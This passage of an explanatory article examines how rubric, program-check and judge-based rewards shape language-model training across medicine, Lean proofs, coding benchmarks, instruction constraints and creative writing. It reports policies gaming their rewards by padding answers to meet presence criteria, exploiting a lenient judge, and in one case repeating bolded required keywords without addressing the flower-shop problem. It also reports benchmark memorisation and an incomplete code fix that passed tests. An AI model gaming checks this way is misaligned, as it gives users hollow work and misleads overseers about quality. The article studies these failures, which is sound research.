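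| Length | Presence criterion met | Absence criterion met | Reward, weighted 90 to 10 | Reward, weighted 50 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sentences | 33% | 67% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 60 sentences | 70% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.50 |

In this model, tripling an answer's length nearly doubles the reward when presence criteria carry nine tenths of the weight, but makes no difference when presence and absence criteria are weighted equally. Real answers accumulated faults more slowly than in the model, since scores on absence criteria fell by only two points while the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

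Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how these quantities correlated for each prompt across eight checkpoints. The share of presence criteria met had a correlation of 0.53 with length, 0.44 with the number of factual claims and 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims. Its correlation with the proportion of claims that were incorrect was about zero, so answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more errors because they made more claims. The share of absence criteria met did not correlate with length.

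These correlations don't show causation. Length and presence scores both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together are correlated. The balance of weights may not be the whole explanation either, since Ryu and colleagues gave absence criteria more weight and their model still won only 8.5 percent of medical comparisons.

### Easy to check and easy to satisfy

The total rubric score rose by 13.5 percentage points. When each category's improvement is multiplied by its weight, claims, lists, topics and safety advice account for about 13.1 of those points and style for about 0.6, while absence criteria lowered the total by about 0.2. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from criteria that a reader can check by looking for a particular passage, which were also the criteria that a policy could satisfy by adding text.

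Safety advice is the clearest case. The share of these criteria that the answers met more than doubled, but the judges' safety rating, given without the rubric, fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61. A sentence telling the reader to consult a doctor is easy to recognize and to add to any answer, but it doesn't correct a wrong dose elsewhere in the answer.

This counts against the common view, which implies that the rest of a text shouldn't get worse when the score on a checkable criterion rises. Someone who holds that view could reply that the criteria worked and the rubric failed because of what it left out. The reference judges did confirm that the trained model met more of the criteria, and completeness, the quality they mostly stand for, improved. The reply seems right, but it doesn't much help a developer who chose checkable criteria because they seemed safe to optimize.

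The results don't show that taste criteria are safer. The style criteria were mild ones, such as clear language, and the original model already met more than half of them, so scores on them had less room to improve. None of the ratings covered voice or originality.

Whether a criterion requires something to be present or absent predicts these results better than whether it is checkable or a matter of taste. "The answer contains no incorrect medical statements" isn't a matter of taste, but a judge has to examine every statement to verify it. A judge can verify "the answer lists three symptoms" by finding the list. Developers who keep only the criteria that a cheap judge can easily verify will probably end up with a rubric made mostly of presence criteria.

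### Human preferences and other exceptions

All of these findings depend on language models as reference judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. Requiring a unanimous verdict hardly changed the score (80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science), which suggests that the three models mostly disagree with the experts on the same criteria. The models may share biases, or the experts' own verdicts may be inconsistent.

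GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, three to seven points below the panel's members. The answers being judged came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against any of these judges. The gap between the judges was modest on these ordinary answers, but it became very large once a policy was optimizing against the weaker judge.

Human readers judged rubric training more favorably in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70 percent of comparisons, plus or minus about 5 points. They judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8 percent of the rubric items, compared with 73.8 percent for the original model's. The experts were lenient about individual items, but that doesn't explain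 why they preferred one plan to the other. Rubric training can therefore produce work that people find better, at least when they want a plan that covers more ground.

Gains have also persisted when judges didn't use the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained systems to retrieve material and answer questions from it. Two judges from different model families ranked every system trained with the experts' rubric above the one trained on a dense reward from retrieval signals alone.

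Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of answers with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Those figures come from the best of ten checkpoints, which inflates the score but doesn't obviously explain the shorter answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, answers became 4.1 times as long in medicine with the weak judge, but only 1.6 times as long in science with the strong one.

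## Do criteria checked by a program hold up under training?

Most of the undeserved credit in the medical and science runs came from an LLM judge's lenient reading. A program that applies a fixed rule removes that problem, but the rule may cover only part of the goal. A proof checker covers everything that makes a proof valid, software tests cover less of what makes a program good, and a word count covers almost nothing that makes an essay good.

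### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

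Although this wasn't a training experiment, it still shows how a proof checker holds up when proofs are selected for passing, since anyone who writes a Lean proof has to revise it until the kernel accepts it. An LLM judge reading 17 million lines would probably miss a gap somewhere, but the kernel checks every step, so it catches gaps however long the proof is.

However, the kernel is software, and software has bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean, which de Moura created, now comes with four additional checkers. One of these, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent, assuming that ordinary set theory is. Adding checkers helps more than adding LLM judges to a panel, because programs written separately in different languages are unlikely to share a bug, while language models often share biases. According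 to *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who created con-leche, has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false.

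Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive but accidentally also requires *n* to be a multiple of 4. Fermat proved this weaker statement in the seventeenth century. Lean would accept the proof, although it would fall far short of the full theorem. If a policy could choose its own statements and got a reward for every accepted proof, training would favour easy statements.

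A Lean proof can also cover less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to verify because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The statements of other theorems are harder to verify. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, and an error in any definition could change the statement's meaning.

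Even a valid proof of the right statement can lack qualities that mathematicians want. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argues that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, apart from practical problems such as proofs that are hard to update or use too much memory. That suits someone who wants to know whether a program is safe to run, but a mathematician usually also wants to know why a theorem is true. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof with two separate kernels and began a readable guide to it. By November 22 the guide had reached 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. On November 25 a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, less than half a percent as long as the original. Lean accepts both versions, so its verdict does not favor the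 shorter one.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about a similar problem on a larger scale. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they support formalizing mathematics with AI but warn that a rushed, poorly done effort would probably do lasting damage. Such damage would be displacement even if the kernel never made a mistake.

### Software tests

A program should work in every situation its users encounter, but a test suite covers only some of them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, measures whether a model can fix real problems in code. The model sees the code and a description of the problem, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

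OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests reject correct solutions. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 didn't consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One task is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints, but its tests fail unless the solution includes a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description.

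The second reason is that some of the tasks were in the models' training data. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. While working on a task that required `edit_only`, a parameter the description didn't mention, GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

Because of these flaws, the benchmark partly tests memory. About 82 of the audited tasks were flawed, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the tasks could score at most about 84 percent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 percent. Such tests would also make bad rewards. Suppose 16 drafts fix a bug correctly, but only one uses the function name the tests require. GRPO would give that draft an advantage of +3.9 and each of the others −0.26, so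 the policy would learn to guess names.

Tests can be too lenient as well. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so models have passed them with incomplete fixes. This is exploitation if the criterion is "the change fixes the problem", since an incomplete fix gets credit without meeting it. If the criterion is "the change passes the tests", the fix does meet it, and this is displacement, because the criterion leaves out part of the task.

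Code changes that pass tests can also have faults the tests don't measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder. METR cautions that the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback, so their rejected changes may have needed only another revision.

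### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. For the first version, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The developers wrote criteria for what they would accept into their own projects, and marked some as blockers. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. The benchmark uses several kinds of check, including these:

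| What the check covers | How it works | When the change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Runs tests on the changed code | All tests pass |
| The model's own tests | Runs them on the original, broken code | They fail |
| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much | The change stays within set limits |
| Code quality | A language model reviews the change | Its score reaches a threshold |

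The check on the model's own tests is useful because a test that passes on the broken code can't be testing the fix. But no test of behavior would catch a fault that Lu and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.8's work on another task, which required all warnings to go through one new function. For warnings of several lines, the model used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same for now as if every line went through the function, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings will go there.

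Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43 percent more blocking criteria than the previous version and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in related code that the prompt didn't mention. The best model at its launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, compared with 54.6 percent on the previous version. Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

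These scores show room for improvement, but not that the criteria would hold up under training. FrontierCode covers more of what maintainers want partly by having a language model grade some criteria, which means a generator could again learn to exploit the judge. Cognition's developers look for such weaknesses in advance by writing deliberately bad solutions that might pass, but a model in training would make far more attempts.

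### Word counts, required words and formats

Of these cases, text constraints are the most similar to a writing rubric. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, has 25 kinds of constraint that short programs can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. Many models score above 80 percent on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general. It has 58 new kinds, including a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50 percent on IFBench.

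Pyatkin and colleagues then used GRPO to train models on IFEval's constraints and 29 others that appear in neither benchmark. A program checked whether each constraint was met, and the reward was a weighted sum of these checks. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. The last column shows a second method, which added a reward model trained on preferences. AlpacaEval 2 is a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare answers.

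| Benchmark | Before training | Program's verdicts only | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, constraints used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench, new constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2, general quality | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The model did get better at following constraints it had never trained on, with its score rising by 19 points. The gain was much larger on IFBench's constraints about words (from 7.0 to 48.1) than on those about counting (from 45.3 to 53.1). Pyatkin and colleagues also trained the model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, with similar shifts for other constraints. It did worse than when the training range included the test range. A program can check all of these constraints, so the results don't show whether the skill extends to an instruction such as "keep the tone friendly".

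General quality fell sharply, but the model's scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks changed much less (from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K, for example), so it hadn't simply become less capable. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed, and it rated the untrained model's answers higher.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model. If a user requests a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best possible answer will look odd to a judge that isn't shown the request. Some loss of quality is therefore unavoidable when the model does what the user wanted. But this can't explain much of the fall on AlpacaEval 2, where most prompts are ordinary requests.

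In one extreme case, the prompt gave the trained model a problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices. It also required at least 972 words, four particular keywords, the word "interview" at least five times and six highlighted sections. The model's answer repeated the required words in bold, over and over, and never mentioned the flower shop. A program can check every one of those constraints correctly and still give this answer full marks. This is nearly pure displacement, and much cruder than the bloated medical answers that LLM judges rewarded.

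The reward model reduced this problem. If *V* is the reward for meeting the constraints, *S* is the reward model's score and *α* is a threshold near the average score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose a prompt has one constraint, worth 1 point. A good answer gets 2 points if it meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. A list of keywords that meets the constraint gets 0.5, so it still beats a good answer that misses it. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting loss in instruction following as slight, but the gain on new constraints shrank from 19 points to 4.5. The reward model restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the generalization, although differences in the training settings may account for some of that. The policy could also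 exploit the reward model itself.

### Five criteria in one reward

*Rubric as Reward*, a study from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, combines checked and judged criteria in the same task. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. Their rubric had five criteria:

- The final answer is correct.
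- Each step is valid according to Z3, a program that checks logic.
- The answer follows the required format.
- The reasoning makes use of the premises.
- The reasoning is complete.

A program can check the first three criteria, but the last two require judgment. The researchers trained the model with GRPO under five versions of the reward and tested it on 166 hard problems. The model trained with separate, machine-checked criteria did best, answering 51.8 percent correctly, 6.6 percentage points above the baseline. It also did better than the model trained with a reward that merged the same checks into a single signal.

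The improvement is about 11 more correct answers. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points, so luck could explain much of it. More relevant here, *Rubric as Reward* found that training improved performance on the machine-checked criteria but worsened it on the judged ones, a trade-off it calls an "optimization tax." Versions of the model with nearly the same accuracy also differed considerably in the quality of their reasoning.

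A possible explanation is that the criterion works like an absence criterion, because each extra step is another chance to make an error. A policy could then improve its score by leaving out steps, which would make its reasoning less complete. Medical rubrics with mostly presence criteria pushed answers toward adding text instead. However, a judge had to score completeness and use of premises, so part of the decline could reflect that judge's preferences.

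Adding formal proofs to the reward lets a program check more of a model's reasoning, but not all of it. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards a model for a correct answer, a proof that passes a checker, and agreement between its reasoning, proof and final decision. Its checks don't verify every step the model writes in ordinary language, so a sound proof can still accompany a poor explanation. The method also requires no proof when the answer is "unknown", so it can't reward one in that case.

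### How quality can fall when every verdict is correct

A check run by a program resists exploitation if the program applies the rule correctly and the policy can neither choose the rule nor tamper with the program. The checks on the Riemann proof met these conditions unusually well. The statement came from Mathlib, and the checkers worked on an exported copy that code hidden in the original files couldn't affect. Word-count checks also meet them easily. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs only for criteria they can settle by extracting something from the answer and comparing it with a known target, and leaves the rest to a judge.

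Displacement depends on something else, namely how many of the drafts that pass are bad in other ways. Models can often meet a constraint before any training. When *VerIF* (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, their success rates were more than 20 percent higher than with one attempt. Training can therefore raise compliance by making drafts of a kind that the model already writes more common. In an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy *π*<sub>0</sub>, the best policy is

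$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, training multiplies the probability of every passing draft by the same factor. Good and bad passing drafts therefore stay in the same proportion to each other. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts for a prompt with a constraint:

| | Meets the constraint | Misses it |
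|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 200 | 600 |
| Poor answer | 100 | 100 |

Before training, 30 percent of the drafts meet the constraint and 80 percent are good answers. If training makes every draft meet the constraint, only 200 in 300, or 67 percent, will be good. Quality falls even though the program never makes a mistake. Best-of-*n* selection has the same limit. More attempts make it more likely that at least one draft passes, but they don't make a passing draft better.

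Combining constraints can make this much worse. For example, 1 percent of a model's drafts might be keyword lists that always meet every constraint, while the rest are good answers with a 50 percent chance of meeting each one. With four constraints, 1 in 16 good answers would meet them all, so lists would make up 14 percent of the passing drafts. With six, they would make up 39 percent. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt helped compliance generalize, so adding constraints could improve compliance but also make displacement worse.

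Every proof that passes the check is valid, so heavy optimization can still produce real theorems. For code, METR's figure suggests that maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes. These results fit the common view's prediction that program-checked criteria resist exploitation best, but they contradict its prediction that the rest of the text won't get worse. Before training, developers can estimate the risk by having people read a sample of the model's passing drafts, although training may still produce kinds of text too rare to appear in that sample.

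## Do style, voice and creativity drift under training?

The common view is that a model trained on judgments of its writing quality will drift toward whatever the judge likes. Developers have since trained models on scores for stories, letters and answers to open-ended questions, and some had people read the results.

"Drift" can mean three different things, which need different measurements. Suppose that a policy trains on a judge's scores for short stories:

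| What happens | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise but readers see no improvement | The judge's average score goes from 6 to 8, but readers choose the new stories only half the time | Readers compare stories from before and after training without knowing which is which |
| The outputs converge on one manner | Most stories now open with rain and end with a letter from a dead parent | The policy writes many stories for one prompt, and a person or program counts how many really differ |
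| The judge's taste replaces the readers' | The stories become ornate, which the judge likes, but most readers wanted them plain | Policies train with different judges, and readers choose between their styles |

A policy can have one of these problems without the others. For example, it could write the same excellent story every time, and a reader who saw only one copy would have no complaint.

### When the score and the readers part

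In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained models on mostly Chinese writing prompts and compared two kinds of judge. One, a reward model trained on about 200,000 pairs of texts with a marked preference, gives each text a single score. The other reads two texts, writes down principles for judging them, criticizes both and scores each from 0 to 10. During training, this second judge compared every draft in a group with one draft chosen at random from the same group. A draft that won got an advantage of +1, and any other draft got −1.

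Both policies started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The in-house score below comes from a separate reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences and found to agree well with human judgments.

| Training | WritingBench | In-house score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Single-score judge | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Comparison judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |

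The policy trained on single scores got the best WritingBench result of all the models tested, even though some of its answers had become gibberish early in training. It had also learned to explain how well its text met the request. These explanations made up about 22 percent of its average answer, versus 4 percent for the policy trained by comparison.

The single-score judge was nevertheless more accurate on fixed texts, picking the text people preferred in 64.7 percent of creative writing pairs, compared with 57.5 percent for the comparison judge. Here again, accuracy before training was a poor guide to the resulting policy, although the two runs also used different training algorithms.

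People compared a second set of policies, which started from a model that had already learned to write from examples. On 166 prompts, they rated the policy trained by comparison better than its starting model 47 times, worse 13 times and about the same 106 times (64 percent). This is good evidence that training on judged quality can produce writing people prefer, though the gain was modest.

The same policy beat one trained on single scores by 28 to 18, with 120 ties. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time. Single-score training failed badly when the policy started from a raw model, but people could hardly detect any harm when it started from one that already wrote competently. The self-praise in *OPD Before RL* also depended on what the policy had learned beforehand.

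### Rewarding quality or constraints alone

Writing prompts often combine a matter of taste with a requirement that a reader can check, such as a witty slogan of at most 15 words. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the reward covers only one of the two. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,739 writing prompts. The quality reward came from a model trained on people's choices of the better text in 200,000 pairs. The constraint reward came from Qwen2.5-72B, which turned each prompt's requirements into a checklist and passed a draft only if it met every item.

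| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| Quality, with a penalty for broken constraints | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The first two benchmarks measure writing quality, and the last two measure how well a model follows instructions. WriteEval is the share of prompts on which Claude 4 Opus preferred the policy's text to the one that human experts had chosen as the best of six leading models' texts. (Liao and colleagues give the quality-only policy's WritingBench score as 7.05 in their table but 6.35 in their text. Both are above the original model's score.)

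Training on quality alone improved the writing but made the policy worse at following instructions, while training on constraints alone raised the ComplexBench score but made the writing worse. So rewarding quality can displace whatever the reward doesn't score, just as rewarding checkable criteria can. The constraints-only policy's score fell by 0.6 points on IFEval, where programs check the constraints. The policy may have learned to produce what a language model judges as meeting a constraint, though the drop is small enough to be noise.

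The quality-only policy reached the highest quality reward in training, and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking. The benchmark scores suggest that some of the improvement in writing was real, at least in Claude's judgment, but that the longer answers broke more word limits and format rules.

The penalty in the last row of the table pushes the reward of every draft that breaks a constraint below the group's average. Suppose three drafts score 8, 7 and 4 for quality, and the best one breaks a constraint. Without the penalty, GRPO would reinforce that draft the most. Deducting 4 points from its score makes the rewards 4, 7 and 4, which average 5, so only the second draft gets a positive advantage.

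Human graders then rated texts for 200 of the prompts. They preferred the penalty policy's text to the quality-only policy's in 45.5 percent of comparisons and to the text of the policy trained on the average in 33.5 percent, with the rest being ties or losses. They also found the quality-only policy's texts satisfactory less often than those of the two mixed-reward policies, both for following instructions and for content. The content scale mostly covered accuracy, logic and depth, so these ratings are little evidence about voice.

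One of the printed examples does concern style. The task is to write a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, using prescribed first and last sentences for the body. The quality-only policy wrote a warm letter without the required opening and got 3 points. The policy trained on the average of the two rewards included both sentences but wrote formulaic text between them, and got 2.

### Measuring convergence

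Detecting convergence requires many drafts for the same prompt and a way to tell real variety from paraphrase. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures against human judgment. Three people compared the breadth of three models' ideas on 50 practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. Semantic entropy agreed with their majority verdict at a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.49. Three measures based on repeated words scored only 0.34 to 0.37, probably because they count a paraphrase as something new.

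Semantic entropy groups drafts that imply one another and adds up the probability of each group:

$$H=-\sum_i P(C_i)\,\log P(C_i)$$

Here *P*(*C<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of group *i*. Ten paraphrases of one idea have an entropy of 0, while five equally likely ideas have an entropy of log 5, or 1.61. Even this measure agreed only moderately with people's judgments, and solving a practical problem is a different task from writing a story.

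Current models often repeat themselves by such measures. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) collected 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and used a classifier to group answers with the same meaning. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each averaged only 2.8 groups per prompt and GPT-5.4 averaged 5.5, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, averaged 18.1. These models differ in many ways, so the figures don't show how much of the sameness comes from training on judged quality. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, Yan and Cheng (2026) list loss of diversity as a known failure of optimizing image models too.

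### Training for variety

Albalak and colleagues think rewarding creative answers is partly self-defeating. Reinforcement makes a successful answer more likely to recur, but an original idea stops being original once the model repeats it. They call this the creative paradox. To avoid it, they train one model to write a short hint, called a primer, for a second model that answers the prompt and is left unchanged. When the prompt was to describe the first thing a time traveler notices in a new era, one primer suggested an object that shouldn't exist in that era. The second model then described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks, whereas without a primer it had described a shimmering sky.

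A primer earns a higher reward if the resulting answers are good and differ from one another. Some runs also rewarded deviation, or how far the answers are from those the model gives without a primer. Albalak and colleagues compared priming with two methods that train the answering model directly on quality multiplied by diversity. DGRPO measures diversity by the distance between embeddings, and DARLING measures it by how many of the other answers a classifier labels as different in meaning.

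| Method | Quality | Average distance | Distinct groups | Groups that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 | – |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Priming | 88.2 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| DARLING with deviation | 88.4 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| DGRPO with deviation | 77.3 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| Priming with deviation | 85.7 | 33.4 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

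The last column counts only groups of answers that score above the untrained model's average quality for the prompt and differ from all of that model's sampled answers by at least a set distance.

Adding a reward for deviation to DGRPO increased the average distance between answers but reduced the number of distinct groups. Both can happen at once because average distance doesn't measure how many different ideas there are. If 64 drafts consist of 32 copies each of two unrelated stories, the average distance between drafts is 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 64 drafts are different stories, each 0.5 away from every other, the average is 0.50, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss the difference.

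Sampling more drafts for each training step helped DGRPO only up to a point. As Albalak and colleagues increased the number of drafts from 8 to 64, the answers moved further from the untrained model's. Measures that combine quality, deviation and variety peaked at 32 drafts, still below priming's scores, and then fell. Quality was lower at 64 drafts than at 8 (69.1 compared with 77.3), and so was variety (24.5 distinct groups compared with 33.4), even though the reward included a term for diversity.

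Priming also worked with models that were not involved in the training. It raised the average number of groups from 2.8 to 18.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 5.5 to 32.3 for GPT-5.4, and their quality scores rose slightly. These models can evidently write far more kinds of answer than they usually do, so the sameness of their usual answers is at least partly a default that a different prompt can change.

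All the trained methods in the table rewarded diversity, so the experiment can't show how much variety a policy loses when it trains on quality alone. A language model assigned the quality scores, and surprise was one of its criteria. Readers might rate the primed answers lower than the model did.

### The reward's mark on style

DGRPO and DARLING used the same reward model to score quality, but their policies ended up with opposite styles. The table shows the versions trained with deviation.

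| | Untrained | DGRPO | DARLING | Priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 261 | 23 | 410 | 141 |
| Words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 20.9 |
| Answers with a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% | 8% |
| Change in function words | – | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

Function words are common words, such as "the" and "of", that carry little information about a text's topic, so a change in how often a model uses them suggests a change in style. When asked to name one fighter from the Ultimate Fighting Championship, the DGRPO policy gave a name and a nickname, while the DARLING policy gave the same name and added a bulleted analysis of the fighter's psychology and legacy.

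How each reward uses the quality score may be part of the explanation. DGRPO passes the score through a threshold, above which a better answer earns hardly any extra reward. DARLING uses the raw score, so its policy could keep increasing its reward by adding whatever the reward model scores highly. But DARLING also trained for ten passes through the data, compared with two for the others, and it measured diversity differently.

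In these results, changing the reward produced policies that write very differently, which supports the common view's prediction that policies trained under different graders will end up with different voices. This comes close to testing the whole prediction, but nobody measured whether the policies' spelling stayed the same, and a full test would also need readers to say which voice they wanted.

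Albalak and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by changing only the judge's instructions. The judge graded the primers, not the finished answers. Under the standard instructions, it scored each primer on five merits, such as how specific it was and whether it suggested a way of thinking, and averaged the scores. Under the alternative, it started from 100 and deducted 10 points for each of three serious faults, such as piling up unrelated strategies, and 3 points for each of four minor ones.

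| | Average of merits | Penalties for faults |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a reward for deviation** | | |
| Distinct groups | 39.5 | 34.1 |
| Groups that pass the filter | 16.1 | 10.4 |
| Quality | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| **With a reward for deviation** | | |
| Distinct groups | 45.3 | 48.4 |
| Groups that pass the filter | 22.8 | 21.5 |
| Quality | 85.7 | 83.6 |

Without a reward for deviation, the penalty judge cut the number of distinct groups that passed the filter by 35 percent. Albalak and colleagues explain that it discouraged faults but never rewarded a useful hint, so the primers became safe and clean but did little to vary the answers. When the reward included deviation, the difference largely disappeared, because the policy was again directly rewarded for departing from ordinary answers.

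The two judges correspond roughly to presence and absence criteria. In the medical runs, presence criteria encouraged long answers, and adding absence criteria seemed a natural remedy. Here, the judge that looked only for faults produced less variety. It would still give a primer with all seven faults 58 out of 100, so its narrow scoring range may explain some of the effect. The confidence intervals for 16.1 and 10.4 don't overlap, but they reflect variation between prompts, not between repeated training runs.

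### Changing rivals instead of a fixed score

Hong, Curless and colleagues (2026), in *COMIC*, argue that a fixed score is the wrong target for humor. Whether a sketch is funny depends on the context and the viewer, and slapstick and dry wit have no common scale. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule can combine people's rankings into one consistent ranking without giving up some desirable property. A standard example has three viewers with these rankings:

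| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Slapstick | Dry wit | Surreal |
| Ben | Dry wit | Surreal | Slapstick |
| Cleo | Surreal | Slapstick | Dry wit |

Two of the three prefer slapstick to dry wit, two prefer dry wit to surreal comedy, and two prefer surreal comedy to slapstick. No single score can match all three majorities.

The COMIC system writes comedy sketches and turns them into short videos. It divides the scripts into populations called islands, each with its own panel of language models as critics. Each script competes against every other script on its island. The critics choose a winner, and a model uses their comments to rewrite the losing script. No model's weights change. A script's score is the chance that it beats a random current rival, so a script can win in one round and lose in the next because its rivals have improved.

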